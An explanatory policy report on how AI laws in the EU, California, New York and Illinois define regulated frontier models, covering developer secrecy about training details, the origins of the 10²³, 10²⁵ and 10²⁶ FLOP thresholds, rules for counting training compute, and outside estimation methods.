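# Defining Regulated Classes of AI Models When Training Details Are Undisclosed

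## What a legal definition needs to know, and what developers keep secret

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that place extra duties on the companies that build the most powerful AI models. In California, for instance, developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office. Every such law has to define a regulated class, meaning the set of models or developers that its duties apply to. This is harder than ordinary legal drafting because most of the relevant facts are not public. As a rule, only the developer knows in full how large a leading model is, how much computing went into it and what data it learned from.

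*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that when a rule's boundaries are vague, a company unsure whether it is covered may overcomply out of caution, or undercomply by accident and face punishment. Vague boundaries also weaken protection for the public and lead to more litigation over what the rule means.

### What goes into a model

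The models in question are neural networks. A neural network contains a very large set of numbers called parameters, or weights. Its architecture determines how those numbers combine to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The parameters start out more or less random. The developer then runs training data, such as text, images and computer code, through the network and adjusts the parameters a little at a time so that the network predicts the data better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures a chip's speed.

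After this long first phase, the developer trains the model further, on chosen examples or by rewarding good answers. This post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, works through problems and declines some dangerous requests.

Lawmakers use parameter counts and training data as proxies for a model's potential for harm, which is harder to measure. Larger models trained on more data have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if misused. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since rescinded, described the models of concern as having at least tens of billions of parameters. The EU's AI Act lists the number of parameters and the quality or size of the data set among the factors its regulator may consider. The kind of data can matter too. According to *Legal Considerations*, the executive order set a compute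 threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Training compute has had the most attention. It grows with model size and data set size, so one number reflects both. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that compute was the most suitable metric then available because it correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outside parties can verify it.

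Architecture alone tells a regulator little about a model's danger, but it affects how to interpret other figures, such as parameter count. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, distinguishes dense models, where all the parameters are active, from sparse ones, where only a small subset is. Two models with the same parameter count can therefore require very different amounts of calculation. A law also has to settle whether to count the compute used in post-training, which can add both abilities and safeguards. According to the California Department of Technology, the compute figure that makes something a "frontier model" under state law includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications by the developer.

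Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations* warns that definitions with nested proxies tend to stop matching their purpose, partly because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. *Training Compute Thresholds* concedes much of this. It recommends using compute as a first filter to find models that deserve closer scrutiny, but advises against using it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take.

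The word "model" also lacks a settled definition. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, compared with 43 of "AI model". The EU's AI Act has a category of general-purpose AI models, roughly those that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, but according to the paper's conference abstract, the Act doesn't define "AI model" itself. Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, and that a system is the model plus everything around it, including the interface that handles inputs and outputs.

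The distinction between a model and a system determines which duties a company has. Under the proposed definition, a company that adds a filter to somebody else's model has built a system, while one that retrains the parameters has changed the model itself. The second company is a downstream modifier and may take on the duties of a model provider. Courts already have to draw this distinction. Sun and colleagues report that a Chinese court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat over its obscene output but did not fault the underlying model, because the court found that components of the system had elicited the output.

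### What developers publish

Developers used to publish much more about their models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of parameters (175 billion), the make-up of the training data and the training compute. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the data set and the training method, citing competition and safety. Withholding these details has since become normal among the largest developers.

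The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a recurring study by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large models that can serve as the basis for many applications. The December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company either discloses adequately or does not. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

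The fall since 2024 partly reflects a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and only nine carried over unchanged. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its flagship model in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

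Companies score even lower on the facts that a legal definition might use. The table covers eight of the 13 companies and gives the percentage of indicators on which each disclosed enough. "Data properties" includes the size and composition of the training data. "Model information" covers the model's size and architecture, the computing needed to run it, and any other models it derives from.

| Developer and model | Compute | Data properties | Model information |
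|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 100 | 40 | 75 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 44 | 20 | 75 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 22 | 20 | 75 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 13 | 26 | 15 | 38 |

Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute their final training run used, and both projects were modest. IBM put the whole cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its own at $7–8 million. Wan and colleagues observe that the models with the highest estimated compute come from the developers who disclose the least, so the information is missing for the models that a law about powerful models would cover.

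The documents of 2026 look much the same. Developers publish a system card with a new model, describing its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about one page on data and training and well over sixty on tests. For an earlier model, GPT-5.2, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the training data as information from the public internet, from partners, and from users, human trainers and researchers, which would fit almost any large language model.

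Developers disclose much more about what their models can do than about what went into them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reports that the company treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, though not novel ones, and compares its hacking skills with those of named predecessors. Outsiders should still be cautious about relying on such results. Of the 13 companies in the Index, 12 published capability results, but only two released the code and prompts that would let others reproduce them, and none disclosed how far the test material overlapped with the training data.

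Two recent disclosures reveal a little more. EU law requires a public summary of training content, so OpenAI (2026) issued one for GPT-6 Astra, with a section for the types of data and their overall size. OpenAI also states there that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one, which directly affects its classification and would be hard for outsiders to establish. In early December 2026, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reported a statement by Anthropic's chief science officer that most Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold for a frontier model. A bound like this is useful even without an exact figure, because applying a threshold only requires knowing which side of it a model falls on.

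When developers don't disclose training compute, outsiders depend on estimates, chiefly those of the research nonprofit Epoch AI. Its database holds 1,102 "notable" models, and Our World in Data reports that about half have no compute figure. GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found no developer-reported figures for the leading models, and hardly any rough estimates for those of the past year. She adds that the estimates can be off by up to a factor of 30. With an error that large, the true figure for GPT-6 Astra could be anywhere from about 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the low end of that range is below California's threshold.

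### Why they keep it secret

The usual explanations for this secrecy are competition, security and litigation. Wan and colleagues point to copyright suits, which give companies good reason not to list their training data sources; Anthropic settled one such suit for $1.5 billion. They also suggest that companies that have invested heavily in hardware see details about their compute as a competitive advantage. These are outside researchers' interpretations, and the companies themselves say less about their reasons. Anthropic and Google have cited security as a reason for withholding some kinds of information, though both describe how they protect their model weights from theft.

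Wan and colleagues doubt that such pressures explain everything, because IBM faces the same law and market and earned every available point on data and compute. They conclude that openness is largely a company's choice. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because IBM sells mainly to businesses, and a developer with a $10 million model gives away less by describing it than one competing to have the strongest model.

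OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company wants to be "extremely transparent". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the same month that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Ritchie replies that both companies already have their compute figures and could publish them within a day.

Bommasani and colleagues take the trade secret objection seriously but think it is weaker than companies suppose. Publishing what competitors already know does a company little harm. Companies can give genuinely sensitive information to the government in confidence, provided the government can keep it safe.

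### Who has to know

That second option matters a great deal for definitions, because a rule can work without the public knowing the training details. The developer has to be able to tell whether its own model is in the class, and somebody else, usually a regulator, has to be able to catch a developer that gets the answer wrong or lies about it. Nobody else strictly needs to know. Income tax works this way. Few people publish their earnings, but taxpayers know what they earn and the authorities can audit them.

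Training compute is already partly under this arrangement. Developers know their figures, and Ritchie notes that reporting duties require them to. A few regulators have some information, while researchers, journalists and customers mostly have none.

The arrangement fails if no one can challenge what the developer says. Bommasani and colleagues warn of "widespread null compliance", citing earlier AI policy in New York that let regulated companies decide for themselves whether they were in scope. When a company files nothing, an observer cannot tell whether it is out of scope or ignoring the rule.

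Leaving the public out also has drawbacks, even when a regulator is well informed. Regulators have limited staff, and Bommasani and colleagues note that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot harm from a technology. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly channel information into private disclosure, and argues that private disclosure alone cannot earn public trust. For the narrower job of deciding which models are in a class, outsiders are best treated as a second check, valuable mainly when the regulator is slow or short of resources.

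### What a good definition has to do

California has put its own answer into statute. Each year the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions in its frontier AI law, and section 22757.14(b) of the Business and Professions Code lists five things it has to take into account. In the text that the California Department of Technology has published, they are, in substance:

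1. similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, with a duty to align with a federal definition so far as that fits the purposes of the state law;
2. input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
3. how far a developer can determine, before it begins to train or deploy a model, whether the definition will cover it, with earlier determinations preferred;
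4. how complex the determination is, with simpler ones preferred;
5. external verifiability, with a preference for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify.

Stakeholder input concerns procedure, while the other four concern the definition itself. Alignment spares a company from counting the same thing in different ways for different governments. Early determination is fairer because a company can prepare for duties it sees coming, and some duties can't be met without it. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of rules on how developers handle training data, which a developer can hardly follow if it learns only after release that it is in the class. Simplicity makes it less expensive to find out who is in the class, and verifiability guards against the New York problem.

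These aims conflict. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when it draws up its budget, but an outsider may need to monitor the computing facilities to confirm the number. Outsiders can rerun a test of dangerous capabilities, but only once the model exists. They may have no way to observe the size of the training data. No single measure satisfies every aim, so a drafter has to choose which weakness to accept and find another way to compensate for it.

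The five considerations also omit whether a definition covers the right models, although the same section earlier asks for definitions that apply to models and developers "at the frontier". A definition can be under-inclusive, leaving out models the law was meant to reach, or over-inclusive, covering models or companies it was not meant to reach. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate both errors with thresholds based on company size, which could miss DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a hugely influential model, and could cover a giant from another industry that is only trying AI out. Some error is unavoidable because most risks increase gradually and any threshold imposes a sharp cutoff.

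Drafters can choose whether to run more risk of covering too many models or too few, sometimes by choosing between "and" and "or". *Legal Considerations* illustrates this with SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered a model if it passed a compute threshold *or* could be expected to perform as well as models that did. This reduced the risk of covering too few models, since better methods might produce equally capable models with less compute. The final version covered a model only if it passed the compute threshold *and* cost more than $100 million to train, which reduced the risk of covering too many models as computing became cheaper.

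Bommasani and colleagues sort the available criteria into four types:

- Developer-level criteria look at the company, for example its revenue or number of employees.
- Cost-level criteria look at the resources that went into a model, and training compute belongs here.
- Model-level criteria look at what the model can do, for example how well it finds weaknesses in software.
- Impact-level criteria look at reach, for example how many commercial users a model has.

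They advise starting from the purpose of the law. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups can exempt companies with low revenue, one that fears misuse can test models for the dangerous capability, and one that worries about society's dependence on a few models can count users. Training compute would seldom be the first choice under this approach, since hardly anyone objects to computation itself. Yet it is by far the most common criterion in existing AI policy, largely because fairly authoritative methods exist for counting it and a developer can estimate it before training begins.

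## Writing a training-compute threshold

Training compute became the usual criterion partly because the alternatives were harder to specify. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by what it can do. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission says these models have too many capabilities and uses for a precise list to be feasible. It chose a compute figure instead, which avoids separate thresholds for model size and training data. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" and has kept the option of changing its approach.

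The AI Act also relies on developers being able to forecast their compute. A provider must estimate its compute before the main pre-training run begins, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold for systemic risk. A 2025 study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, suggests that developers are sure enough of this estimate about one to three weeks before that run starts, though this is an inference from limited public information. Under California's law, a person who has started training a model and intends to use more compute than the threshold is already a frontier developer.

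When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider also knows how many chips the developer is using and for how long, without seeing its data or the model's design. According to *Training Compute Thresholds*, cloud providers hold enough information about workloads to estimate the size of a training run, but regulators may need new legal powers to obtain that information. If a developer trains in its own data centre, no cloud provider holds this information.

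A training-compute threshold is useful only if compute is related to a model's ability. The same study reproduces an Epoch AI analysis of 231 language models, in which larger training runs produced models that predicted text better. Compute also gives some indication of average performance across many tests, but it is a poor guide to performance on any single task.

### The thresholds in law

The table gives the main thresholds as they stood in early December 2026. In each case a model must exceed the figure, not just reach it.

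| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Effect of passing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Indicates a general-purpose AI model | Non-binding, but the basis for the Commission's enforcement |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ | Rebuttable presumption that the model belongs in the systemic-risk class | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
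| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the federal government | Revoked |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶, and a training cost above $100 million | "Covered model" | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | "Frontier model" | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | "Frontier model" | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | "Frontier model" | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
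| Great American AI Act | 10²⁶ | "Frontier model" in federal law | Discussion draft of June 2026 |

New York's rewritten law and Illinois's law follow California's definition almost word for word. California enacted *SB 53* (2025) in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and the rewritten text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

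The federal draft would keep the figure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft defines a frontier model largely as the states do, though it would add a revenue condition for all frontier developers. The draft is still some way from becoming law. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes it as a way to gather comments before anyone introduces a bill.

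These numbers differ in legal force as well as in size. The EU's 10²³ FLOP threshold is only a first indication that a model is general-purpose, and it can be wrong in both directions. The European Commission gives the example of a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and generates text, but is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. A model below the threshold can also be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, but the provider may try to prove otherwise.

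The state laws allow no such exceptions. They define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how capable it is. How compute is counted therefore matters more in the United States, because a developer whose model is just over the threshold cannot avoid the classification by showing that the model performs badly.

### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ came from

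The American figure, 10²⁶, comes from Executive Order 14110. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the order's threshold is still the reference point for most state bills. Export officials also used 10²⁶ in a 2025 framework for controlling the transfer of model weights abroad.

The argument for California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations was mostly about money. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 quotes the argument that companies training at this scale spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it, so the law would reach only well-resourced developers. A rough calculation supports this. A current chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, averaging 40% of that, would need about 69 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the training run alone would cost about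 $140 million. The threshold is therefore a reasonable test of which developers can afford to train such a model, but it is not evidence that models become dangerous at that level of compute.

The origin of 10²⁵ is less clear. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, even the experts advising the Commission had to infer it, concluding that legislators "likely" set it to catch models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. The paper finds no clear answer to where the threshold should be, and it describes the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk as poorly understood. It recommends raising the threshold to 10²⁶ because the experts wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and feared that 10²⁵ would cover hundreds, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk.

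That fear rested on a very uncertain forecast. The study's projections of how many models would have passed 10²⁵ ranged from 25 to 2,007 across three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10²⁶ (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. By that count, the EU's existing threshold of 10²⁵ covered about eighteen models, close to the number the experts wanted, while a threshold of 10²⁶ would have covered three. The true numbers are certainly higher, since Epoch AI has no estimate for many recent models, but the count still weakens the claim that 10²⁵ was plainly too low.

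### Two ways to calculate the number

A developer can estimate a model's training compute from the model's design or from how much it used its chips during training. The European Commission describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines, but accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%.

The architecture-based method suits large language models:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

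A token is a small chunk of text, often a short word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the network makes its prediction, takes about two (a multiplication and an addition). The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

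6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model is well over the EU's threshold for systemic risk and at roughly a third of the American one.

Only active parameters count in this formula, which matters for sparse models. A sparse model might have 2 trillion parameters but use only 400 billion for each token. Its training compute on the same data is still 3.6 × 10²⁵, but someone who put the full 2 trillion into the formula would get 1.8 × 10²⁶ and wrongly conclude that it was a frontier model under state law. The Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters, but the Commission offers it only for dense models, where the two counts are the same.

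The formula omits some computation that grows with the length of the texts, but this seldom matters much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, *Training Compute Thresholds* reports that the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. However, only around 5% of that model's training used very long texts, and a model trained mostly on them would need the detailed calculation.

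The hardware-based method ignores the design of the model:

**training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier step to finish. With 20,000 chips, a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 40% utilisation and a run of 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the sum is:

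20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A developer can calculate its training compute more accurately than anyone else can because it can read the actual utilisation from its logs. *Training Compute Thresholds* gives the usual range for language models as 20% to 60%. With the same chips and the same 90 days, the result would vary from 3.1 × 10²⁵ to 9.3 × 10²⁵ across that range.

Peak speed also needs care because it depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. Halving the precision, say from 16 bits to 8, roughly doubles the speed. If the 20,000 chips in the example ran at double the peak speed and the same utilisation, they would perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in the 90 days, and the model would cross the American threshold. A developer that trained in the faster format but used the data sheet's speed for the slower one would count only about half of its compute.

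The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. This is cruder than discounting less precise operations, but much harder to exploit. The state laws cover "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't leave the class by switching to whole-number arithmetic. *Training Compute Thresholds* is more open to a discount. It discusses an experimental design that stores each parameter in about one bit, and suggests that the 6 in the formula might fall as low as 0.16. In the example, that would cut the total from 3.6 × 10²⁵ to about 10²⁴, far below the EU's threshold. But the study derived 0.16 from energy savings, so the figure is a poor fit for a law that counts operations.

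When both methods are available, their results tend to agree fairly closely. Across 23 pairs of estimates, *Training Compute Thresholds* found that the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. It proposes that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the two examples above described the same project, the geometric mean would be about 4.7 × 10²⁵. The gap between them would also be worth asking about, because a hardware figure can include work that the developer left out of the other formula. The Commission did not adopt this proposal, and providers may use whichever method they prefer.

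### How eight small models produced 10²³

The European Commission gives more evidence for its lowest threshold than legislators gave for the higher ones. It started from a recital of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, under which models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose. To translate this into compute, the Commission estimated how much was used to train eight unnamed but widely used models of about that size.

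| Model | Parameters | Basis of the estimate | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10²² |
| B (generates images) | 1 billion | 200,000 chip-hours | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| G | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| D | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²³ |
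| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| H | 1 billion | 370,000 chip-hours | 6.5 × 10²³ |

The line sits near the bottom of this group. It doesn't reproduce the recital's test, though. Model A has the most parameters of the eight and is the only one clearly below the threshold, while Model C has fewer than a billion and is above it. What separates them is data: Model C learned from about eleven times as many tokens. (The formula counts a token every time the model sees it. Model G had only 61 billion different tokens and went through them 164 times.)

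The result also depends on the Commission's assumptions and its choice of models. For Models B and H, the Commission worked from chip-hours and assumed 50% utilisation. At 30%, which is well within the normal range, Model B would fall below the threshold, at about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP. The choice of models mattered more. An earlier draft of the guidelines included several models that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, using less than 10²³ FLOP. The Commission made a defensible policy decision to remove them as unrepresentative of what the Act should cover, and changed the threshold.

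### What goes into the count

Both formulas give the compute for a stretch of training, but a developer also has to know which stretches to include. Legislators have given very different amounts of guidance on that. The state laws' only guidance is the sentence that adds later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" to the original training run.

The European Commission has a different rule for counting compute at each of two thresholds. For the 10²³ threshold, a provider counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, it counts cumulative compute, which in principle includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The broader rule comes from another recital of the AI Act, which lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples.

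*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) goes further. It proposes seven principles for drafting such a rule, the first of which is to count all the technical compute that a developer spends on a project, whether or not the final model strictly needed it. The paper argues that developers could shift compute into any exempt category to stay under the threshold. It makes the same criticism of guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, because that guidance leaves out discarded branches of development and recomputation.

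**Pre-training.** Everyone counts the main run. It is harder to decide when an update becomes a new model, and a company might rename an update to restart its count. The European Commission prevents this by treating everything the provider does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model, both before and after release. It also expects providers to keep monitoring total compute, so a model can cross the threshold long after its release.

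**Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning** count under all three approaches, but they used to add little to the total. *Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on examples took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, post-training took about 20% of the total compute.

Counting only parameter updates can also miss most of the compute used in reinforcement learning, where the model first produces many attempts and then learns from the ones that score well. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move, more than 500 times the roughly 10¹¹ FLOP it used to learn from it. *Training Compute Thresholds* would count both, because those moves were useful only for training that particular model. The Commission's cumulative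 rule also counts both, but it leaves out the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model, which scores another model's answers.

Experts disagree about whether to count post-training meant to make a model safer. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers don't cut safety work to stay under a threshold. They would require an auditable justification for each exemption. *Training Compute Thresholds* advises against exempting safety training, since it often improves capabilities too and the two effects are hard to separate. The second view seems better for a compute count. If safety training is a small share of the total, counting it will rarely change a model's class, whereas an exemption would invite arguments about every fine-tuning run. The Commission takes roughly this position.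 It exempts evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) because they don't improve the model, but it doesn't exempt safety training.

**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models generated. Under the European Commission's cumulative rule, a provider that uses private synthetic data must count the compute used to generate it, including compute spent on samples it rejected. If a model generates 100 samples and the provider keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. If a data-generation experiment fails and the provider discards all the samples, none of the compute counts. This exemption makes sense in principle because a failed experiment adds nothing to the model, but it gives providers some freedom to decide what was a failed experiment and what was a heavily filtered data set.

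Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, because a provider may be unable to tell it from other text on the internet. Read literally, the exemption would also cover data that a provider generated and published itself. Casper and colleagues, who anticipated this problem, would also exempt free, open resources, but they suggest still counting anything the same developer released within, for example, the six months before the project began.

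*Training Compute Thresholds* argues against counting the compute used to generate most synthetic data, because the data can be used for many models, much as human writing can, and an auditor would struggle to establish which model produced it. The paper acknowledges that the recital supports counting it. The state laws don't mention synthetic data, so a California developer has to decide whether generating it is part of "the original training run".

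Casper and colleagues add that developers can trade compute for money when they obtain data. Paying people to write examples is expensive but uses no compute, while generating them by machine is cheap but uses a lot. They therefore recommend separate thresholds for compute and cost, with a model included in the class if it meets either one.

**Discarded runs.** A developer may train several versions of a model and release the best. Casper and colleagues would count the compute for every version, because training the others helped the developer find the best one. The European Commission excludes compute that helped only through what the developer's staff learned, so most abandoned experiments don't count. The Commission's rule is easier to apply, because research serves many models at once and there is no natural way to divide its compute among them. Casper and colleagues concede that basic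 research is a grey area. Their argument is stronger for near-identical final runs, which clearly served one product.

**Recomputation.** The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that are needed again in the backward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and recalculate them later. The chips do perform these extra operations, but they don't train the model any further. Repeating the whole forward pass would add two operations per parameter per token, changing the 6 in the formula to an 8 and raising the total by a third. The European Commission excludes recomputation, and Casper and colleagues object to excluding it. The Commission's position is better, since two identical models should not fall into different classes because one developer was short of memory.

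**Other models.** In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The European Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. Casper and colleagues would count it unless the teacher was a free, open model from someone else. They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of less than $6 million excluded the cost of training the model that helped teach it.

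A developer can also build a new model by combining the parameters of existing ones. The Commission would add up the compute used to train all of them. For some combinations, *Training Compute Thresholds* would count only the largest model's compute, on the reasoning that combining models adds less ability than the sum suggests. For ten models of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, the first method gives 8 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold, and the second gives 8 × 10²⁴, which is below it. The study acknowledges that its approach would let a developer hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

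### One project, several totals

An invented project shows how much these choices matter. The amounts are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the American threshold is 10.0.

| Work | Amount | European Commission, cumulative rule | State laws | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 6.0 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.5 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
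| Generating private synthetic data | 3.0 | Counts | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Abandoned training runs | 1.5 | Excluded | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Recomputed activations | 2.0 | Excluded | Not mentioned | Counts |
| **Total** | **14.0** | **10.5** | **7.5 to 14.0** | **14.0** |

If the developer counts only the compute that the state laws expressly name, its total is 7.5 × 10²⁵ and it has not trained a frontier model. If it also counts the synthetic data, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ and it has. A careful lawyer could reach either conclusion without misreading the statute. If every amount were a tenth as large, the choice of rule would also decide whether the model crossed the EU's threshold. The Commission's narrower rule would give 7.5 × 10²⁴ and its cumulative rule 1.05 × 10²⁵, but the guidelines specify which rule to use.

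Measurement error can have the same effect. Under the European Commission's 30% margin, a provider that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. *Training Compute Thresholds* instead suggests letting developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. It argues that an error of this size rarely matters because the thresholds are a factor of ten apart. That is true of most models, but not of one whose developer planned for it to finish just below a threshold.

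A drafter can reduce this room for manoeuvre without settling every technical question in the statute. Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that lists each activity, its estimated compute and the reason for any exemption, so that an auditor could recalculate the total under different rules. The EU asks for part of this. A provider that crosses 10²⁵ must report its compute to two significant figures and explain how it estimated it, and the Commission expects providers to document their assumptions in any case. The state definitions specify neither a counting method nor a margin of error, though New York's law lets its regulator make rules, which it might use to supply them.

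## Estimating training compute from outside

When a developer keeps its training logs secret, outsiders have to estimate each number in them and multiply the estimates together, which also multiplies the errors. The database behind most published figures assigns each figure one of three confidence labels. Epoch AI's *Estimation* defines these so that, 90% of the time, a "Confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 31.

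Even an estimate labeled "Confident" has a ninefold range, almost as wide as the gap between the EU and American thresholds. The label reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and data set size, so the compute estimate is sometimes more certain than the label indicates.

### Chips and running time

The hardware-based method is easiest to apply when a developer has named its chips and running time. Epoch AI works through one such case, OpenAI's image model ImageGPT. OpenAI had written that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning 2,500 days of work for one chip of the type V100. It had not given the number format, so the estimators assumed 16 bits, at which the chip's peak speed is 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. They also assumed 30% utilisation. With 86,400 seconds in a day:

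2,500 × (1.25 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Large training runs typically reach 30% to 50% utilisation, so a wrong guess within that range changes the compute estimate by a factor of 1.7 at most. Assuming the wrong number format can cause a larger error. MedBERT was trained for a week on one V100, but its paper does not report the number format, which could change the estimate by a factor of four.

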